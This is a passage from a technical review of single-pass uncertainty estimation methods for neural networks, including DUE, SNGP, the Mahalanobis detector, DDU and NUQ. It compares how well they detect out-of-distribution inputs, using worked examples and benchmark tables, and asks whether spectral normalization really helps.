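1. Compute the features of 1,000 random training images. Group them with k-means, an algorithm that finds cluster centres, and use the centres as the first inducing points.
2. Set the length scale to the average distance between pairs of these features.
3. For each batch, apply spectral normalization, make predictions and update everything together: h, the inducing points, their values and the kernel settings.

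The updates maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which cannot exceed the log marginal likelihood. The ELBO rises as predictions fit the labels better and falls as the distribution of the inducing values moves away from the prior. To make a prediction, DUE runs the network once, draws 32 sets of logits and averages their softmax probabilities. The entropy of this average is the uncertainty score.

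Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, since using 1,000 made no significant difference to accuracy or to the likelihood of the test labels. With ten, one pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network.

DUE can work with so few inducing points because training gathers each class into a cluster, and one point can then represent thousands of images. If each inducing point lies in a different cluster, DUE's variance behaves much like DUQ's distance to the nearest centroid. DUE can also do regression, which DUQ cannot because its loss works only for classification.

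DUE learns a constant prior mean for each class. Far from the data, the logits return to these constants, so the prediction is uniform only if the constants are equal. In a two-class problem with constants of 1 and 0, the means alone would give a distant input a confidence of 0.73. The constants may end up similar on a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10, but the training objective doesn't require it.

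### What happens as the training set grows

More training data should reduce uncertainty near the data and leave it high elsewhere. SNGP's approximation can violate this because each cosine extends over the whole feature space, so a training example in one region helps determine weights that also affect the function in distant regions. Each class has only 1,024 weights, and enough varied data can constrain all of them tightly, making uncertainty low even far from the data.

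Suppose we do regression with τ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the vectors φ of the training examples are spread evenly over all 1,024 directions. With N examples, P is then (1 + N/1,024)I, and the variance is 1/(1 + N/1,024) everywhere. It is 0.51 with 1,000 examples and 0.001 with a million, even where there is no data.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a one-dimensional regression task in which the training points form two groups with a gap between them. They trained SNGP and DUE on 1,000 points and then on a million from the same distribution:

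- SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points. With a million, it was as narrow as in the regions that contained data.
- DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar in both cases. In the formula for one inducing point, more data can shrink q, but the term 1 − exp(−d²) remains.

The predictions of an ensemble of ten networks did not return to any prior in the gap, but some uncertainty remained even with a million points. An exact Gaussian process could be fitted only to the 1,000 points.

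The effect may be weaker in classifiers. If training has gathered the features into a few tight clusters, the vectors φ cover few of the 1,024 directions, and the variance can stay high in the others. The factor p(1 − p) also reduces the contribution of each confidently classified image.

However, small variations within clusters add up over many examples. In the regression example, with a million examples, a direction that accounts for only 1/100,000 of the squared length of the vectors φ still adds 10 to P. This cuts the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.09.

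Liu and colleagues describe a variant of SNGP for endless streams of data, which updates P with a moving average instead of a sum. P then settles at a level that depends on the batch size, not the total number of examples. This would stop the variance from shrinking in empty regions, but extra data would no longer reduce it near the training points either. The comparison with a million points used the ordinary sum.

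Liu and colleagues responded in their 2022 paper with the same kind of regression task. The exact Gaussian process had a mean near zero and a high variance wherever there were no data. Random Fourier features approximated it closely, apart from small waves caused by the repeating cosines. The inducing-point version did not return to its zero-mean prior in the gap in the data or at the two ends, and its predictions there depended on the locations of the inducing points.

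They say the example isn't meant to show that random features are better, and that newer inducing-point methods may fix the problem. If their inducing-point model learned a constant mean, as DUE does, that could also produce a non-zero mean away from the data.

The two experiments are compatible because one shows SNGP's variance failing and the other shows the inducing-point model's mean failing. In regression, the variance is the main signal of uncertainty, so SNGP's failure is serious. In classification, confidence depends mostly on the mean, so a mean that doesn't return to zero could be the worse failure. With very large datasets, SNGP's mean may not return to zero either, because the data then influence the weights more than the prior does.

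### Gaussian methods for ordinary networks

A simpler method applies the Laplace approximation to the output layer of an already trained network. It uses the features h(x) directly, without cosines. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't make confidence fall with distance.

In the earlier toy example with one feature t, the difference between the logits is 2t. If the weight of 2 has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of t². By the mean-field formula, the confidence is 0.84 at t = 1, 0.94 at t = 3 and 0.96 at t = 10. As t grows further, the confidence levels off at 0.961 instead of approaching 1, but it never returns to 0.5.

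Gillis and Trappenberg note that last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in the features. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* tests whether this matters by comparing last-layer methods with methods that linearise the whole network. These linearised methods treat the output as a linear function of small changes in every weight, which gives a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on all the layers.

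In principle, the full method can detect an input that the last layer can't. Let h(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = 1 and b = 0 after training, and let the output weight be 1. The last layer receives a feature of 1 for both (1, 8) and (1, 0), so it gives them the same variance. The derivative of the output with respect to b is x₂, which is 8 for the first input and 0 for the second. With 100 training points and a prior variance and noise variance of 1, the variance of b is about 0.03. This adds 1.9 to the output variance at (1, 8) and nothing at (1, 0).

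In the paper's experiments on regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer method nevertheless matched the full one with much less computation. In the theoretical analysis, which covers networks with random weights, the last-layer method does worse only when the training set is much larger than the network's width, and the experiments suggest that this disadvantage disappears after training.

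The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. The toy example shows this can't be true when collapse is total. The experimental results would make sense if the last layers of the tested networks still preserved most of the useful differences between inputs.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, place Gaussian processes inside a trained network. Their method, GAPA (Gaussian process activations), could therefore pick up differences that later layers remove. It works as follows:

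1. Run the training data through the frozen network and store the inputs to a chosen layer's activation function.
2. Compress the stored values with k-means.
3. For a new input, find the 50 nearest cluster centres and compute the Gaussian process variance from those alone.
4. Pass this variance through the remaining layers to the output.

Bergna and colleagues prove that using fewer points can never lower a Gaussian process's variance if the kernel and noise stay the same. Step 3 can therefore make a familiar input look too novel, but it can't make a novel input look too familiar. The proof doesn't cover step 2, which replaces real data with cluster centres. If a cluster is shaped like a ring, its centre lies in the empty middle, and the variance would be low there.

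GAPA sets the prior mean equal to the original activation function, so the network's logits don't change. This preserves accuracy but keeps the mean from returning to zero far from the data. In the toy example at t = 10, the difference between the logits is 20, and the variance would have to reach about 6,200 to bring the confidence down to 0.6. For such inputs, the variance is a more useful warning than the confidence. Bergna and colleagues report that GAPA matched or beat other methods for trained networks in calibration and detection.

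### Ambiguity and competing explanations

DUQ's certainty score can't distinguish an ambiguous input from a novel one. Suppose two centroids are 2 units apart and ℓ = 1. An ambiguous input halfway between them has a top score of 0.61, and so does a novel input 1 unit from one centroid, on the side away from the other. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

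A Gaussian process output layer gives a variance for each logit as well as a mean. With two classes, a mean logit of 0 suggests an ambiguous input if the variance is low and a novel input if it is high. Both cases give a confidence of 0.5, so a score based on confidence can't distinguish them. Random samples of the logits preserve the difference, and the entropy score used for ensembles can be applied to those samples.

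The variance in SNGP still does not depend only on novelty, because the factor p(1 − p) can make it higher among clear training digits than among ambiguous ones.

Fortuin and colleagues extend SNGP to model ambiguous labels. Their method, HetSNGP, adds a second source of randomness to the logits, and a small network predicts its size from the features. It can learn, for example, that people often confuse certain dog breeds in ImageNet. The Gaussian process still accounts for distance from the data, but the final class probabilities combine both sources of uncertainty.

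None of these output layers can represent explanations of the data that need different features. Suppose every training image in class A is a red circle and every one in class B is a blue square. One network might learn to use colour and another shape, and they would disagree about a blue circle. But if a single network's features contain only colour, a blue circle has the same features as a blue square, so DUQ, SNGP and DUE would all confidently assign it to class B.

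Fortuin and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation describes only one solution. For a fixed h, it misses little, because the penalised cross-entropy loss has a single minimum in β. However, training from different starting weights can produce different versions of h, which the approximation leaves out. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend combining several SNGP networks in an ensemble whenever possible, although this brings back the extra computation that single-pass methods were meant to avoid.

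## Is it enough to measure density in feature space?

DUQ, SNGP and DUE replace the softmax layer, which changes how the whole network trains. A simpler approach keeps the ordinary classifier and, after training, fits a probability density to the features of the training data. It then treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector of this kind that works with any trained softmax classifier. It models the features of each class c as a Gaussian cloud around the class mean μ_c. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means in each direction. The detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class,

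d_c² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and uses the smallest of these distances as its uncertainty score.

Suppose a class has mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common among training images, while the second is four, which is very rare.

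The log density of class c's Gaussian is −½d_c² plus a constant. The constant is the same for every class because the classes share Σ, so a large distance to the nearest class means a low density.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. Expanding the squared distance gives hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the same for every class, plus terms linear in h. The shared term cancels when the densities are converted into class probabilities, and the linear terms produce exactly a softmax layer. The features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian, although other distributions lead to the same layer. The cancelled term grows as features move away from the origin, so softmax loses some of the information needed to detect novel inputs.

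They added two refinements. Input preprocessing changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, which in their experiments separated familiar and unfamiliar images further. The other refinement computes the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, they found:

| Score | AUROC | SVHN images accepted (FPR95) |
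|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 68% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.939 | 45% |
| With input preprocessing | 0.983 | 8% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| With both | 0.991 | 4% |

More than half of the improvement over softmax comes from the refinements. They also need tuning, since a logistic regression on validation samples sets the weight of each layer. If those samples include unfamiliar images, the detector has been tuned on examples of what it is supposed to detect. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on familiar images alone preserved performance.

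### The DDU procedure

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, suggest that the Mahalanobis detector needed these refinements because nothing constrained the feature extractor. Their method, DDU, dates from 2021. It combines a constrained extractor with a plain density estimate:

1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy, using residual connections and spectral normalization.
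2. Run the training images through the network once more. For each class, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features, and the class's share π_c of the images.
3. For a new input with features z = h(x), compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density.
4. If q(z) is low compared with the densities of training images, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax output.
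5. Otherwise, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty.

A clear 7 should have high density and low entropy. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 should have high density and high entropy, if the training set contains similar scrawls. A shirt should have low density, and its entropy is then irrelevant.

DDU also changes the shortcut connections that skip over a downsampling block. The usual shortcut uses only one pixel from each 2-by-2 patch, so changes to the other three don't affect its output. DDU uses the average of all four pixels instead.

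Softmax entropy can't replace feature-space density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier ensemble example, each member's entropy was zero for the shirt and 1 bit for the scrawl, so any single member would rank the shirt as less uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy under an ensemble but the members disagree more about one of them, at least some members must give that input the lower entropy.

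### Why one mixture model cannot serve both purposes

DDU's Gaussians could also be used to classify inputs. Bayes' rule turns them into class probabilities, π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) / q(z), and the entropy of these probabilities could measure ambiguity. DDU keeps the softmax layer because the Gaussians that model density best usually don't give the best class probabilities.

Suppose the model has a single feature, and the training images form two equal clusters, class A at −3 and class B at 3, each with a variance of 0.25. In each cluster, 10% of the labels are wrong, so the correct prediction at 3 is 0.9 for class B and 0.1 for class A.

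- **Fitting the density:** One narrow Gaussian on each cluster describes the features perfectly. But at z = 3 the Gaussian for class A is practically zero, so the model gives class B a probability of almost 1.
- **Fitting the probabilities:** If the means stay at −3 and 3, the Gaussians must overlap enough to give 0.9 at z = 3. This requires a variance of 8.2. The density in the empty region at z = 0 is then about 4% higher than at the clusters.

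The two aims coincide only when the classes are cleanly separated. Mukhoti and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by replacing the softmax classifier with the fitted Gaussians. Accuracy barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.9%, but ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.041.

Label errors can also distort DDU's density estimate, because step 2 groups the features by label. In the example, class B has 90% of its points at 3 and 10% at −3, which gives it a fitted mean of 2.4 and a variance of 3.5. With class A as the mirror image, the density is 0.094 in the empty middle and 0.103 at the clusters, so DDU would barely distinguish an input between the clusters from one inside them. A mixture fitted without labels would avoid this problem.

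### The evidence for DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC on three unfamiliar datasets, averaged over 25 runs. One of these datasets, Tiny ImageNet, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
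| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU, which uses a single network, roughly matched the ensemble and was as accurate as the ordinary classifier. Its lead over SNGP was large on SVHN but only 0.002 on CIFAR-100. Other groups have found much lower scores for DDU. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), for example, report 0.936 on SVHN in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to ImageNet and to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

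Giving each class its own covariance matters most for detecting near-OOD inputs. With a shared covariance, as in the Mahalanobis detector, AUROC was slightly higher on SVHN (0.984) but fell to 0.829 on CIFAR-100 and 0.825 on Tiny ImageNet. A shared covariance can make an unusual input near a compact class look typical. If a feature has a variance of 4 in one class and 0.25 in another of the same size, the shared variance is about 2.1. An input 2 units from the compact class's mean then has a squared distance of 1.9, but using that class's own variance would give 16.

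CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images, so it can't show whether a method confuses ambiguity with novelty. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of generated digits that have several plausible labels. They used clothes from FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar images. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, softmax entropy was high for ambiguous digits as well as for clothes. It separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.999 for feature density.

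The density helped less in older architectures without residual connections. Its AUROC was 0.890 in a VGG-16 and 0.714 in LeNet, a small early network, where it did worse than softmax entropy (0.842). Feature collapse would explain this, since a shirt with the features of a digit also has the density of a digit. But the density could also fit poorly for other reasons, so a low AUROC doesn't establish that features collapsed. It is safer to infer the absence of collapse between two sets of images when their densities don't overlap, because images with the same features would have the same density.

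The most practical test was active learning, which chooses the images to label next. Training began with 20 labelled digits, and each round added the five images with the highest uncertainty, up to a total of 300. When all the available images were ordinary digits, softmax entropy needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, while DDU needed 160. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when images were chosen by how much the networks disagreed.

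The gap widened when the pool held 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 ordinary ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at 50%. Softmax entropy favours ambiguous digits, whose labels do little to improve the network. DDU also beat DUQ, SNGP and an ensemble that used the entropy of its average prediction. A pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one is extreme, but the experiment directly measures a practical benefit.

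Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on increasing amounts of data, which should lower epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average log density rose from −1,715 with 10% of the training data to −1,290 with 20% and −325 with all of it. Softmax entropy stayed roughly level, at 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27. The negative log density correlated with ensemble disagreement at 0.96, but this figure comes from only three pairs of averages.

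### Repairs to the density score

Later detectors change the distance measure, the features or the shape of the density. In 2026, Kim and Yoon compared several of them on OpenOOD, a benchmark with standard test datasets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all unfamiliar datasets. The ImageNet results are also averaged over three networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
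| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis++ (normalized features) | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on all three, so the last-layer advantage that Lee and colleagues found doesn't hold for every network. Ray found a larger gap with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the distance had an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.859 for softmax confidence.

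**Feature normalization** accounts for most of the recovery. Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. Lengths can vary a lot within a class, which stretches each cluster along its direction from the origin. Suppose class A's features point along (1, 0) and class B's along (0, 1), with lengths spread evenly from 5 to 15 and angles that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. The shared variance is then about 4.7 in both directions, and an input at (10, 4) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 3.4 from class A. After normalization the clusters are compact, and the same input has a squared distance of about 28. However, the detector can no longer use the length, which in some networks is a good sign that an input is familiar.

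Ren and colleagues designed **relative Mahalanobis distance** for near-OOD detection. It fits an additional Gaussian to the training features of all classes combined, then subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian from the squared distance to each class. This removes variation unrelated to class. For example, unusual lighting puts a photograph about equally far from its class and from the overall mean, so the two distances cancel.

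The cancellation can also remove real evidence of novelty. Suppose that h keeps both x₁ and x₂ in the running example. The variance of x₂ is 1/3 in both classes, so x₂ = 8 adds 8² × 3 = 192 to both the squared distance from class B and the squared distance from the overall Gaussian. The relative distance of (1, 8) is therefore the same as that of the training point (1, 0), and the detector misses an input that the plain distance would catch easily. An input at (0, 0), between the classes, still stands out.

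**Nearest-neighbour scores** make no assumption about the shape of a class. Sun and colleagues proposed scoring an input by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest training feature vector. If a class forms a ring in feature space, a Gaussian fitted to it has its highest density in the empty middle, while the nearest-neighbour distance there is large. The detector must store and search the training features, which for CIFAR-10 and a Wide ResNet means 50,000 vectors of 640 numbers.

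**Kernel density estimates** are similar, but they add up a small bump around each training point. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use them in a method called NUQ. To save time, NUQ includes only the bumps of the nearest neighbours. Computing its uncertainties for all the ImageNet datasets took about five minutes on an ordinary processor. The researchers got their best results on CIFAR-100 with Gaussians, but on ImageNet the kernel estimate was better, with an AUROC of 0.824 on images of new classes compared with 0.741 for DDU. They suspect that ImageNet features have a more complicated structure than one Gaussian per class can describe.

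Using **several layers** can recover information that the last layer has lost. Ray's 2026 detector combines features from an early and a late layer, and its average AUROC was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it. Using only the late layer lowered the average to 0.927, though it is unclear which two-layer score is the right comparison. Compared with the CenterLoss version, the whole gain from adding the early layer came from SVHN and noise, with none on CIFAR-100. This is plausible, since early layers respond more to texture than to the kind of object. But these are again single runs, and the detector's training included some SVHN images.

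**The pattern of distances** to all the classes adds a little more. MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, rewards inputs that are close to one class and far from the rest:

score = −(smallest d_c²) + α · (variance of d_c² across classes)

Here a higher score means a more familiar input. Suppose two inputs both have a smallest squared distance of 8 in a ten-class problem. If the other nine distances are all 20 for the first input and all 12 for the second, the variances of the ten distances are 13 and 1.4. With α = 0.1, the scores are −6.7 and −7.9, so the second input is rated less familiar.

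The variance alone is a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, and adding it to Mahalanobis++ raised AUROC by only about 0.01. The gain was smallest on ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for the means of 1,000 classes to be equally far apart. Kim and Yoon also tuned α on held-out images from one of the unfamiliar test datasets, so part of the gain could come from the tuning.

Detectors that reshape individual feature values can beat MahaVar on a single architecture. SCALE, one such method, was among the best on a ResNet-50, but its average AUROC fell to 0.636 on Swin-B, a transformer. MahaVar was competitive on the ResNet-50 and the best on Swin-B.

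### Density in many dimensions

All these scores are hard to estimate because features have hundreds of dimensions. Dividing just ten features into ten intervals each gives ten billion cells, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A density estimate therefore has to assume a simple shape or treat large regions as alike.

Even a Gaussian has too many parameters for small classes. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. If a class has fewer images than there are features, its images do not vary in some directions of feature space, and the matrix has no inverse. The density of a new image then depends mainly on the small constant that implementations add to the variances.

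This probably explains a strange result in the data-size experiment. With 1% of Dirty-MNIST, or about 120 images per class, the average log density of test images was around −270 trillion. With 10%, or about 1,200 per class, it was −1,279. The ResNet-18 in this experiment has 512 features, which is more than the number of images per class in the first case but fewer than in the second, so most of the increase probably came from the covariance matrices becoming invertible.

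Kotelevskii and colleagues also found DDU unreliable with little data. On a toy dataset of two crescents, DDU and NUQ gave similar results with 2,000 training points, but DDU's scores became very rough with only 200. When they trained a language model on 1% of CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, DDU was much worse than softmax confidence at choosing which sentences to leave unclassified. They blame DDU's assumption that each class is Gaussian.

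Even a correct density can be a weak signal that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose the features of familiar images really are Gaussian in 640 dimensions. Their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 640, with a standard deviation of about 36. If an input is ordinary in 639 directions but five standard deviations out in the remaining one, that direction raises its squared distance by only about 25, which is less than the normal variation. With ten dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and the same increase would stand out clearly.

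An image whose features sit exactly at a class mean has a squared distance of zero and a higher density than any training image. It would therefore look like the most familiar input, but it would also be an odd one, because no training image has features anywhere near that mean.

A poor density estimate can still rank inputs well. On CIFAR-100, each class has 500 training images, fewer than the 640 features of a Wide ResNet, but DDU had an AUROC of 0.875 on SVHN, compared with 0.774 for softmax entropy. In the active learning experiment, it chose useful images when each class had about 30 labelled examples or fewer.

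### Density and ignorance

Even a perfect density estimate would not directly measure a model's epistemic uncertainty, partly because density depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the training features have a density of 0.4 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 3. Stretching the scale tenfold around t = 1 lowers the density there to 0.04, so an input at t = 3 now appears more familiar than one at t = 1. If the output layer undoes the stretch, the model's predictions and epistemic uncertainty stay the same, even though the density ranking has reversed.

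Feature scale also complicates the data-size check on CIFAR-10, because each amount of data produced a different network with its own feature space. Halving all 512 features of a ResNet-18 raises the log density by 512 × ln 2, or about 355, without adding any knowledge. In a fixed feature space, more images from the same source make the density estimate more accurate but do not change the true density. The density rose with more data, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but better covariance estimates or smaller features could also have caused the rise.

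NUQ puts the missing quantities back. Kotelevskii and colleagues start from the probability that a prediction is wrong. Part of this risk is unavoidable because the labels are noisy. With two classes, the rest is at most twice the error in the estimated class probability. For a kernel classifier with many training points, that error has a variance of

C · η(x)(1 − η(x)) / (N · p(x))

Here η(x) is the true probability of one of the classes, N is the number of training points, p(x) is the density and C is a constant that depends on the kernel. NUQ's epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the square root of this variance.

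Uncertainty therefore depends on the amount of data and how evenly the labels are split, as well as on density. Quadrupling the data halves the uncertainty everywhere without changing p(x). At equal density, the uncertainty is five times as high where η = 0.5 as where η = 0.99, because it takes more examples to learn an even split than a nearly certain label.

The formula can also fail far from the data, because NUQ estimates η from the labels of the nearest neighbours. These neighbours may all belong to one class, which makes the estimated label variance zero. Taken literally, the formula then gives zero epistemic uncertainty, however low the density.

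The extra factors also made little difference to detection on CIFAR-100, where NUQ used the same kind of Gaussian density as DDU. The AUROCs for NUQ and DDU were 0.897 and 0.896 on SVHN, and 0.923 and 0.921 on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes. Density alone was nearly as good at separating one dataset from another, but the other factors should matter more for judging how reliable a prediction is when the input looks familiar.

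## Are the distance constraints what improves detection?

The argument for distance constraints is that preserving distances should prevent feature collapse and so make novel inputs easier to detect. A fair test changes only the constraint and keeps the architecture, output layer and uncertainty score fixed. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959, but the architecture changed along with the constraint. Later experiments separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture more cleanly, and most of those on image classifiers find that the constraint makes little difference.

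### SNGP with and without spectral normalization

Liu and colleagues trained networks with both, either or neither of SNGP's two parts, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process layer. They trained each version ten times on each of several kinds of data. For images, they used Wide ResNets. For text, they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant. The model learned to recognise requests for 150 services, and they tested whether it could detect 1,500 requests that fitted none of them. For DNA sequences, they trained small convolutional networks to identify ten classes of bacteria and tested them on 60 others.

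The table gives the AUROC for each combination:

| Output layer | Spectral normalization | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CLINC | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 0.946 ± 0.005 | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.897 ± 0.01 | 0.640 ± 0.005 |
| Softmax | Yes | 0.945 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.922 ± 0.02 | 0.658 ± 0.006 |
| Gaussian process | No | 0.964 ± 0.006 | 0.835 ± 0.021 | 0.941 ± 0.01 | 0.654 ± 0.006 |
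| Gaussian process | Yes | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.846 ± 0.019 | 0.969 ± 0.01 | 0.672 ± 0.011 |

On images, most of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process output layer. Alone, it raises the detection score by 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.036 on CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalization then lowers the CIFAR-10 score by 0.004 and raises the CIFAR-100 score by 0.011. If the ± values are standard deviations across the ten runs, both of these changes are less than two standard errors, so either could be chance. On the near-OOD pairs, the Gaussian process scores with and without spectral normalization differ by at most 0.001.

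Spectral normalization may still help slightly on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with dropout, ensembles and AugMix. In these three settings and the original one, spectral normalization raised the Gaussian process's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN by 0.010 to 0.015, and lowered it for CIFAR-10 against SVHN by 0.002 to 0.007. With a softmax layer, the effect on CIFAR-100 had no consistent direction.

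When Liu and colleagues combined the gradient penalty with the same Gaussian process layer, AUROC on SVHN was 0.939 for CIFAR-10 and 0.777 for CIFAR-100, both lower than for the Gaussian process layer with no constraint.

Spectral normalization clearly helped on CLINC, raising the Gaussian process's AUROC by 0.028 and the softmax model's by 0.025. The Gaussian process's gain is about six standard errors if the ± values are standard deviations, and about two if they are already standard errors. On the bacteria data, normalization raised AUROC by 0.018 with either output layer.

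These gains don't establish that preserved distances are the cause, because spectral normalization also changes training in other ways. For example, the softmax model's accuracy on the bacteria rose from 84.4% to 85.6%, so the constraint may have reduced overfitting. On CLINC, the constraint cut the Gaussian process's ECE from 0.075 to 0.014, possibly because it kept the features within a range that suited the kernel's length scale. But this wouldn't explain the gain with the softmax layer, which has no length scale.

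In the image experiments, Liu and colleagues used a spectral norm bound of c = 6 on the Wide ResNets, which is too loose to guarantee any lower bound on distances. These experiments therefore test spectral normalization as people use it, not the bi-Lipschitz condition itself.

The condition is easier to satisfy in their two-dimensional experiments. A network with 12 residual layers had to separate two flat ovals or two interlocking crescents. Its first layer expanded the input coordinates to 128 dimensions, and no later layer reduced them, so the theorem about reducing dimensions did not apply. Without spectral normalization, the Gaussian process's uncertainty depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary. Adding it made uncertainty rise with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs. The mechanism can therefore work as intended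 in a simple setting, even though it contributes little on photographs.

### Varying the strength of the constraint

If preserving distances improves detection, networks with tighter constraints should usually detect better, at least until the constraint starts to harm accuracy. Postels and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training networks with a range of constraint strengths on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They found no evidence that detection improved with stronger constraints in methods that used spectral normalization or the gradient penalty.

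Increasing the weight on reconstruction in MIR improved detection on MNIST but worsened it on CIFAR-10, so keeping more information about the input can make detection worse. This may be because background and fine texture vary so much among familiar images that they hide the differences between familiar and novel ones.

The 2022 version of the study gives correlation coefficients, but for a different outcome. Postels and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by up to 180 degrees and measured whether the networks were more uncertain about the digits they got wrong. The correlation between this measure and constraint strength was 0.76 for MIR, 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. DUQ's correlation is strongly negative, so the gradient penalty seems to have made its uncertainty less useful. The values for SNGP and DDU are harder to interpret, because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint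 in those methods, and the sign depends on whether the calculation used the setting or the constraint strength.

Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraints fail because they preserve pixel distance, which means little for images. This is plausible, but their experiments don't rule out other explanations. The MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, and the description mentions no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalization limits how much a network stretches distances but doesn't stop it from merging inputs. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the constraint may have made little difference, since Smith and colleagues found that ordinary training already gave residual networks much of the low-frequency behaviour it was meant to produce.

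### The same constraint with different scores

The 2022 experiments also compared methods that share either a constraint or a way of scoring inputs. Postels and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50:

| Method | Addition to training | Score | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | Spectral normalization | Feature density | 88.4% | 0.663 | 0.638 |
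| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process | 90.3% | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | Feature density | 88.9% | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | Contrastive learning | Feature density | 94.5% | 0.992 | 0.921 |

Models with the same kind of distance constraint had AUROCs on SVHN from 0.663 to 0.925, depending on the output layer and score. Spectral normalization is therefore not enough for feature density to detect well. Of the three density methods, the one with a distance constraint did worst.

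Another likely cause of DCU's lead is that its contrastive pretraining involves much longer training and more data augmentation. The resulting network was about six percentage points more accurate than DDU's, so its features were probably better in general.

The comparison was similar for detecting the network's own mistakes on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Postels and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.833 for SNGP, 0.782 for softmax entropy and 0.673 for DDU, while Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.866. They point out that feature density ignores the class probabilities. Density can be high for a familiar-looking image that lies between two classes, and low for an unusual one that is easy to classify.

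The constraint also slows training. On the ResNet-50, DDU took 2.26 milliseconds per training image, compared with 1.14 for an ordinary network. DDU fits its density after training, so spectral normalization probably accounts for most of the difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had measured a much smaller overhead for DUE on a Wide ResNet.

### Why DDU's scores disagree

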